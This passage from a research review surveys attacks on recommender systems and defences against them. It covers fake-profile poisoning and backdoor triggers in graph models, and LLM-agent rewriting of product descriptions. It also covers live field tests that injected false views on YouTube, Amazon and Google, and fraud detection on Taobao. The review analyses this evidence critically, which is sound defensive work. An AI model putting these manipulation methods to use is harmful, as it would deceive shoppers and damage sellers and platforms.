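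| CopyAttack, MovieLens-10M | up to 30 | 3.8% | 11.7% | 26.0% |
| CopyAttack, MovieLens-20M | up to 30 | 4.6% | 5.8% | 27.0% |
| KGAttack, MovieLens-1M | 75 | 0% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| KGAttack, Book-Crossing | 75 | 19.1% | 70.6% | 93.4% |
| KGAttack, Last.FM | 75 | 19.3% | 24.2% | 45.2% |

Both studies used a much easier test than the one behind the far lower LightGCN rates in the previous section. They ranked the target against only 100 randomly chosen items, so an item placed at random would make the top 20 for about a fifth of users. CopyAttack's 26% and 27% mean that it raised very unpopular films to a roughly average ranking. On MovieLens-1M, KGAttack put the target in the top 20 for 67% of users but in the top ten for only 18%, so for about half the users it landed between 11th and 20th out of about 100. In the full catalogue of 3,532 films, that would be around 400th to 700th.

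CopyAttack's budget is also larger than it looks. On MovieLens-10M, 30 profiles are only 0.16% of the user base, but they averaged 695 films each, so together they would add about 21,000 interactions, or nearly 5% of the total. The attacker needs 50 more accounts to see what the site recommends.

Neither experiment closely resembles Pinterest's system. The models used graphs of users and items, with embeddings of 8 or 16 numbers. The fake accounts were new to the models, but the users whose recommendations changed had been in the training data, so the experiments don't show how well such attacks work on people who joined after training.

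*Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (2023) studies attacks with a different goal, making recommendations worse for everybody. The fake accounts rate obscure items and befriend users in separate communities. The paper measures the damage with NDCG@5, which is higher when relevant items are near the top of a list of five. With fake accounts at 2% of the user base on LastFM, NDCG@5 fell from 0.149 to 0.113 for a fixed GraphSAGE recommender, but only from 0.295 to 0.285 for a LightGCN-based model that retrained on the fake accounts. The two models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that computed embeddings are more fragile. On Epinions, a product-review site, fake accounts with random items and friends caused two thirds as much damage to GraphSAGE as the full attack.

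Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, combine both stages. They train LightGCN together with a generator of fake users, so that later linking one fake user to the target items raises those items' scores for a chosen group. They report in the abstract that the target items' exposure reaches 50% or more for 99% of the target users, while ordinary performance drops by about 5%. The attacker has to control the training, as a dishonest supplier of models might. The generator also sets the fake user's embedding directly, which someone who only opens an account can't do.

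### Changing what an item says about itself

Sellers write their own product descriptions, so they can change the text without making fake purchases. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) assumes an attacker who can edit the descriptions of its own items, but not their prices or images.

Wang, Gao and colleagues tested an attack called TextSimu on four recommenders that take their item embeddings from text. The attacker finds the 50 popular items whose descriptions are most similar to the target item's and extracts keywords from them. Five language-model agents with different personas then rewrite the target's description to resemble a popular item's. The attacker merges the versions, checks how often the site recommends the item, and lets the agents revise the text.

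On a dataset of beauty products, text rewritten by TextSimu put unpopular target items in the top 50 for 2.8% of users of MoRec, which relies least on text, and 7.4% of users of Recformer, which relies on it most. The best earlier text attack reached 0.9% of users on MoRec and 5.9% on Recformer. Attacks that only misspell words or swap in synonyms stayed below 0.2%. On office products, where the catalogue has over 200,000 items, TextSimu reached between 0.9% and 1.3%.

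None of the four recommenders is a graph neural network. The rewritten descriptions were also in the training data, so the attack was poisoning, and the figures don't measure the effect of a new description on a model with fixed weights. PinSage uses a pin's text and image directly to compute its embedding, so rewriting the text could change the embedding, but how much is unknown. The text and image should matter most while the pin has few links. The image may be the better target because it supplies 16 times as many input numbers as the text, but these experiments didn't change any images.

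The same study proposes a detector that gives a language model the first part of a description and compares its continuation with the real one. A close match suggests that a language model wrote the text. The detector also checks whether swapping in the continuation changes how often the site recommends the item. On beauty products, it found 93% of the malicious texts, and 95% of the texts it flagged were malicious. The researchers give a figure of 50% for guessing, which suggests that half of the test texts were malicious. If so, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest ones. At that rate, on a site where 1% of descriptions are malicious, about five out of six flagged descriptions would be honest.

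Relying on content doesn't protect a recommender from fake profiles, either. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, studied a recommender, again not a GNN, that turns each item's content into a short code and generates the code of the next item. They left the content unchanged and added fake histories in which a popular item came just before the target. On a dataset of industrial products, the fake histories made up 1% of the training data. Even when they were otherwise random, they raised the rate at which the target appeared in the top ten by 43 percentage points among users whose latest item was the popular one. Without the popular item, the gain was 0.1 points. The attack worked only after the model was retrained.

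### Systems that update on a schedule

Many large services compute embeddings from the graph but store the results, so they fall between the two designs. Pinterest computed PinSage's embeddings in batches and saved them in a database. *ATLAS* (2026) describes daily or weekly retraining as common for deployed GNNs, which must still supply up-to-date results between retraining runs.

*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (2026) explains why a service might not update its embeddings immediately. On the paper's graph of 194 million nodes and 28 billion edges, one new edge can affect many embeddings, and the system doesn't track these effects as they happen. It periodically recomputes the embeddings of a large group of active users, and separately retrains the model from scratch. A false link can therefore act as an evasion attack when the system next recomputes embeddings,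 and as a poisoning attack when it next retrains the model.

*RankGraph-2* (2026) describes a system at Meta that rebuilds its graph every three hours from the last 24 hours of activity. A build takes about an hour, and new embeddings follow immediately. A fake click that just misses one build would therefore take effect roughly four hours later, and would drop out of the graph after a day.

Fake activity can affect recommendations even after the site deletes the fake accounts. The system keeps each node's most recent embedding from the past week. If an item still attracts real activity, the next build replaces its embedding. If all its activity was fake, the item disappears from the graph, and its manipulated embedding may stay in use for up to a week unless the site deletes that too. The model also trains continuously, so its weights may retain some effect of the fake activity.

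### Delay, persistence, cost and knowledge

| | Stored embeddings | Embeddings computed on request | Embeddings refreshed on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay before effect** | Until retraining | None | Until the next refresh; a second effect may follow at retraining |
| **Persistence after clean-up** | Until the site retrains on clean data | None, if the model hasn't trained on the false data | Until the next refresh, or longer for old embeddings and altered weights |
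| **Ways in** | Fake or paid-for interactions | Interactions, links, text and images | The same as for computed embeddings |

The middle column describes the pure case, in which the site recomputes everything for each request. The systems above don't work that way.

The experiments don't show which design takes less effort to attack. SharpAP attacked stored embeddings with fake accounts equal to 1% of the user base. KGAttack used about 1.3% on MovieLens-1M, but the two studies count hits too differently for their results to be compared. Rewriting a description takes almost no effort by comparison, but it works only for the attacker's own items and only where the recommender uses text.

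The attacks also require different knowledge. SharpAP needs the site's interaction data to train a surrogate. KGAttack needs public facts about the items and a set of accounts that can see their own recommendations, which is more plausible for an outsider. But KGAttack learns by trial and error, so its speed depends on how quickly the site responds. With 75 fake profiles and a check after every three, it needs 25 rounds of feedback. If the site computed embeddings on request, the attacker could complete these rounds as fast as it could create the accounts. They would take about three days if the site refreshed embeddings every three hours, almost a month if it refreshed them daily, and nearly half a year if it stored embeddings and retrained them weekly, which would give the site more time to notice the first accounts.

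## Evidence from recommender systems in service

Testing an attack on a live recommender can change what its customers see, so most researchers attack copies they have trained themselves. Two teams, publishing in 2013 and 2017, instead tried to manipulate live services. Both falsified records of who viewed what, the same kind of records that graph-based recommenders learn from, though neither attacked a model known to be a graph neural network.

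### False entries in one person's history

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, tested YouTube, Amazon and Google search, which all used a person's past activity to choose what to show next. When a user opened a web page that the researchers had prepared, the page made the user's browser send requests in the background, which the service recorded as the user's own views or searches.

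In graph terms, this attack adds false links to one existing user and leaves other users' data unchanged. The attacker needs no fake accounts but can reach only people who open the page.

| Service | What the attack promoted | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Videos from 100 popular channels | New accounts | All 100 channels |
| YouTube | Videos from one small channel | 22 volunteers | 64% of volunteers |
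| Amazon | 3,200 best-selling products | New accounts | About 78% |
| Google, short-term effect | Pages ranked 2nd to 10th | New accounts | 44% moved up |
| Google, short-term effect | Pages ranked 11th to 30th | New accounts | 28% reached the top ten |
| Google, lasting effect | Pages ranked 2nd to 10th | New accounts | 17% moved up |
| Google, lasting effect | Pages ranked 11th to 30th | New accounts | Under 1% reached the top ten |

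The perfect score on YouTube comes from accounts with no other history. YouTube showed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video, but only two depended on the user's history, and in these accounts the false entries alone determined those two. The volunteers had real histories, and 14 of the 22 saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Among the ten who shared their histories, people who had watched more videos tended to be harder to influence, which is expected if genuine links dilute false ones. Exceptions included an account with almost 3,500 earlier viewings that was shown a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

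The short-term effect on Google ended after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. On Amazon, the attack was weaker for less popular products, which Xing and colleagues attribute to these products having few purchases in common with others. Gift cards were an exception among the best-sellers, with a success rate of only 5%, possibly because Amazon favoured its own cards. In simulations, SharpAP's fake accounts were also less effective for unpopular items.

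One experiment also changed data shared by all users. The researchers uploaded two new videos to YouTube and asked volunteers to watch one after the other, which gave the videos 65 and 68 views. YouTube then recommended the second video to new accounts whose histories falsely included the first, but not to new accounts without the false entry. Fewer than 70 views each were enough to link two new videos. This was the closest either field test came to an attack using unseen nodes.

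The attacks mostly affected the researchers and their volunteers. Xing and colleagues report no ethics review and no notice to the companies. They describe their specific attacks as fragile because a service can require proof that a request came from its own pages. The results are 13 years old, so they are weak evidence about whether the same method would work today.

### False links between items

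Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". They assumed that a site builds these lists from a graph whose nodes are items. The weight w(i,j) of a link is the number of times that people visited both i and j, and w(i) is the total number of visits to i. One common measure of how closely two items are related is

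s(i,j) = w(i,j) / √( w(i) w(j) )

The site then lists, beside item i, the items with the highest values. LightGCN scales its links by the same kind of square root, but this recommender has no layers or trained weights. The distinction between evasion and poisoning hardly applies to it, because the counts are both the data and the model.

Suppose people have viewed each of two tripods 20 times along with a certain camera. One tripod has 100 total views and the other has 10,000. The first gets a score ten times as high, so a few fake visits raise the score most for an item that hardly anyone views. YouTube's published design limited this effect by leaving out items with very few views.

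The attacker must decide which items to link to the target and how many false visits to allocate to each. Yang, Gong and Cai formulated this choice as a linear optimisation problem, and their work is a rare example of an optimised attack on live services. On simulated graphs, the optimised plan did better than choosing popular or random items. They report no such comparison for the live sites, so we can't tell how much the optimisation contributed there.

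The attack was meant to promote 20 of 40 randomly chosen items on each of five services and demote the other 20. It ran from a single server for three weeks, after a week spent estimating missing data.

| Service | Where a promoted item appeared, on average | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Beside more than 200 other videos | Popular videos needed more false visits |
| eBay | Beside fewer items than on YouTube | The site hid view counts and gave registered users' visits more weight |
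| Amazon | Beside some items whose lists stayed in use | The site switched to a purchase-based list once an item sold more |
| Yelp | Beside more than 20 other restaurants | Some entries never moved, perhaps because businesses had paid for them |
| LinkedIn | On about 15 more lists than before | Accounts needed full personal details, so the team used five real ones |

On YouTube, more than half of the attempts to get a video onto another video's recommendation list succeeded. For each promoted video, the videos whose lists changed had over 600,000 views in total, or about 3,000 each. But most of those views came before the attack, so far fewer people may have seen the promoted video in those lists, and even fewer may have clicked on it.

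All the false activity consisted of visits. Yang, Gong and Cai didn't test lists based on purchases, because buying the items would have cost too much.

The researchers kept the tests small, reported the attacks to the companies and confirmed that their research was exempt from full ethics review. They knew of no way to get these results without affecting the live systems. Real users may have seen altered recommendations, and the attempts to push items down could have harmed the people who had posted those items.

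The evidence is almost ten years old, and part of it was already dated when it appeared. Google researchers had described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube in 2016, and Yang, Gong and Cai leave open whether their attack would work on it.

### Fake clicks on Taobao

Field tests show what attacks researchers can carry out. Evidence of attacks by other people can come from platforms' own records, if someone can tell the false activity from the genuine.

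The Chinese shopping site Taobao has a strong incentive to look for attacks on its recommender. According to *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), recommendations bring in most of its revenue and traffic, and connect a billion users with two billion items. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which groups of accounts click on popular products and on a low-quality one so that the recommender treats the products as related and shows the low-quality one to more customers.

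This is the same pattern as in the earlier random-walk example, where a fake account bought a popular item P and the target. It requires no surrogate model or gradient.

*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls it a common type of fraud on Taobao. The paper's larger dataset contains about 3.1 million links between 996,090 customers and 381,611 products. About 19,000 of these links are labelled fraudulent and 109,000 legitimate, and the other 96% are unlabelled.

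The labels came from three sources. Taobao's experts identified some of the fraud by hand. The researchers also searched for densely connected groups of accounts and products, passed them to the experts, and labelled clicks as attacks even when the experts weren't fully convinced. Finally, they hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under agreed rules. Yu and colleagues don't say how many labels came from each source, so the 19,000 links include an unknown number of staged attacks.

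Their detector, GFDN, is itself a graph neural network, and works roughly as follows:

1. Remove every customer linked to fewer than α products and every product linked to fewer than β customers. Repeat until nobody else drops out. The remaining group is called the (α, β)-core.
2. Record which customers and products survive for α = 2 and each β from 1 to 11. Accounts that work together on the same products tend to survive longer.
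3. Combine these records with other customer data, and sort the customers into 32 overlapping communities using four GraphSAGE layers.
4. Estimate the probability that each customer is a fraudster.
5. Use that estimate, the customer's communities and the data on both ends of a link to decide whether the link is fraudulent.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged links that had a fraud label, and recall is the share of fraud-labelled links that the method flagged. RICD, the 2021 method, looks for groups of customers who nearly all clicked on the same products. The smaller dataset comes from a public competition.

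| Method | Precision, larger dataset | Recall, larger dataset | Precision, smaller dataset | Recall, smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICD | 48% | 100% | 39% | 62% |
| Survival in one well-chosen core | 84% | 78% | 51% | 84% |
| GFDN | 93% | 98% | 62% | 88% |

GFDN clearly did best, and RICD took around 100,000 times as long to run. But the labels make part of the task easier than it would be in practice. Yu and colleagues labelled a link as legitimate whenever its customer or product had no other links. Step 1 removes exactly these customers when α = 2, so the detector receives a feature that reveals some of the labels. When the researchers left out the core features, GFDN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.69.

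RICD's perfect recall has a similar explanation. At the setting that worked best on the larger dataset, it flagged every link from any customer who had at least two links. This caught all the labelled fraud, but it also flagged the links of ordinary shoppers who had looked at more than one product.

Precision would also be lower on a site where fraud is rarer. About 15% of the labelled links in the larger dataset were fraudulent, and GFDN wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the legitimate ones. If only 1% of a site's links were fraudulent and the error rates stayed the same, nearly six in ten flagged links would be legitimate.

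The test was transductive, with the held-out links drawn at random from the same graph as the training links. A fraud campaign could therefore have some of its clicks in the training data and others in the test set. The results don't measure how well GFDN would catch a later campaign, or one whose organisers had changed their behaviour to avoid it.

Yu and colleagues also tested GFDN on fake ratings, and it detected every account responsible for them. However, they had generated those ratings themselves on two networks of Bitcoin traders, with the share of fake accounts set at 30%, so the result is weak evidence of how well GFDN would detect ratings that sellers buy on a real shopping site.

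Alibaba, which owns Taobao, has used a graph-based system to detect click farming, in which groups of people or accounts produce fake traffic. According to the LNA Lab at the University of Technology Sydney, the system searches for densely connected groups in a graph with billions of buyers and products, and went live for the "Double 11" shopping festival in 2017. The lab reports that the system raised recall by 40%, but doesn't give the starting level or the number of honest buyers flagged. The second omission matters because a detector can raise its recall simply by flagging more accounts.

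### What these cases leave unknown

The Taobao studies are good evidence that people falsify interaction graphs for gain, but they don't measure whether the clicks worked. Neither reports how often the low-quality products were recommended before and after the attack, how much their sales rose, or which recommender was in use. Organised groups probably wouldn't keep paying for clicks they believed to be useless, but they could be wrong about the effect or be selling a worthless service to others.

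There is also no sign that anyone outside a research team computed an optimised attack. In *CoSimRec*'s simulations, simple profiles of the kind used on Taobao had almost no effect on LightGCN with up to 15% fake accounts. The groups' use of such profiles on Taobao might mean that its recommenders are easier to influence than LightGCN, that the groups concentrate on small product categories, or that the attacks mostly fail. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

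The evidence on graph neural networks therefore hardly overlaps with the evidence on live manipulation. Neither field test covered Pinterest, which deployed PinSage. The five services in the 2017 test probably used co-visit counts for at least some of their recommendation lists, although Yang, Gong and Cai inferred this for eBay and Amazon from the names of the features.

### Obstacles on a live site

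An attack on a benchmark starts with the fake accounts already in the data, but on a real site the attacker first has to create them and keep them from being deleted. Mao and colleagues, whose IndirectAD attack used very few fake accounts, point out that many sites limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register. They add that even a few accounts carry the cost of registration and the risk that bot detection, fraud detection or an implausible sequence of actions will expose them. Their experiments didn't include these obstacles.

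Rate limits work even against someone with valid accounts. In the 2013 test, Google treated very rapid searches as automated. None of the services in the 2017 test asked visitors to prove they were human, so the attacks were easier than they might be elsewhere. Yang, Gong and Cai suggest adding such a check and capping how much one registered user can strengthen the link between two items. They also suggest watching for unpopular items that suddenly gain many co-visits, but they lacked the timing data to test this.

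Real sites also rarely show the output of a single model. Taobao's home page has three recommendation areas, each with its own strategy. On YouTube in 2013, false entries in a user's history could affect only two positions in a list of 20 or more. Amazon replaced one kind of list with another as sales rose. A hit rate measured on one LightGCN model can't be used to calculate how many customers would see the item on such a site.

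Attacks are harder to plan when the attacker can't see all of the system's data. On simulated graphs, an attacker who saw only the recommendation lists did about a third as much damage as one who knew the whole co-visit graph. Showing view counts in bands of 2,000 instead of exact numbers cut the damage by about 40% when the attacker relied on those counts, but exact counts are also useful to honest visitors.

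In the 2017 test, recommendation lists took 24 to 48 hours to reflect the false visits, so an attack that learns by trial and error, like KGAttack, would need weeks.

### Advantages for the attacker

None of these obstacles stopped the 2017 test. Anyone can read a public recommendation list, so an attacker can see what worked without access to the model. Yang, Gong and Cai's software checked the lists every 12 hours and dropped approaches that kept failing, which gave it 42 chances to revise its plan in three weeks. Experiments such as the tests of SharpAP leave out this advantage because all the fake profiles are planned in advance and the model is retrained once.

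False activity can also be cheap. Xing and colleagues found sellers offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30 in 2013. Yang, Gong and Cai paid about $10 a month to disguise where their visits came from. We can't use these prices to estimate what an attack on a shopping site would cost now, because they are old and views are cheaper to fake than purchases or accounts with verified identities.

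Partial data is often available as well. Mao and colleagues note that researchers can download large sets of Amazon reviews and of interactions on Steam, a video-game store, and that an attacker could train a surrogate model on them. Data from an unrelated site would probably be less useful, because its customers behave differently.

Stating the budget as a share of all users may also make some attacks look harder than they are. On a site with a billion users, even IndirectAD's 0.05% would be 500,000 accounts, but an attacker who wants to reach the buyers of one type of tripod doesn't need to influence a billion people. The 2017 test changed more than 200 lists per promoted video from one server because the attack targeted videos with modest view counts, where a small number of false visits could compete with the real ones. A seller in a small category may be in a similar position on a graph-based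 recommender, since nodes with few genuine links are also the easiest to influence.
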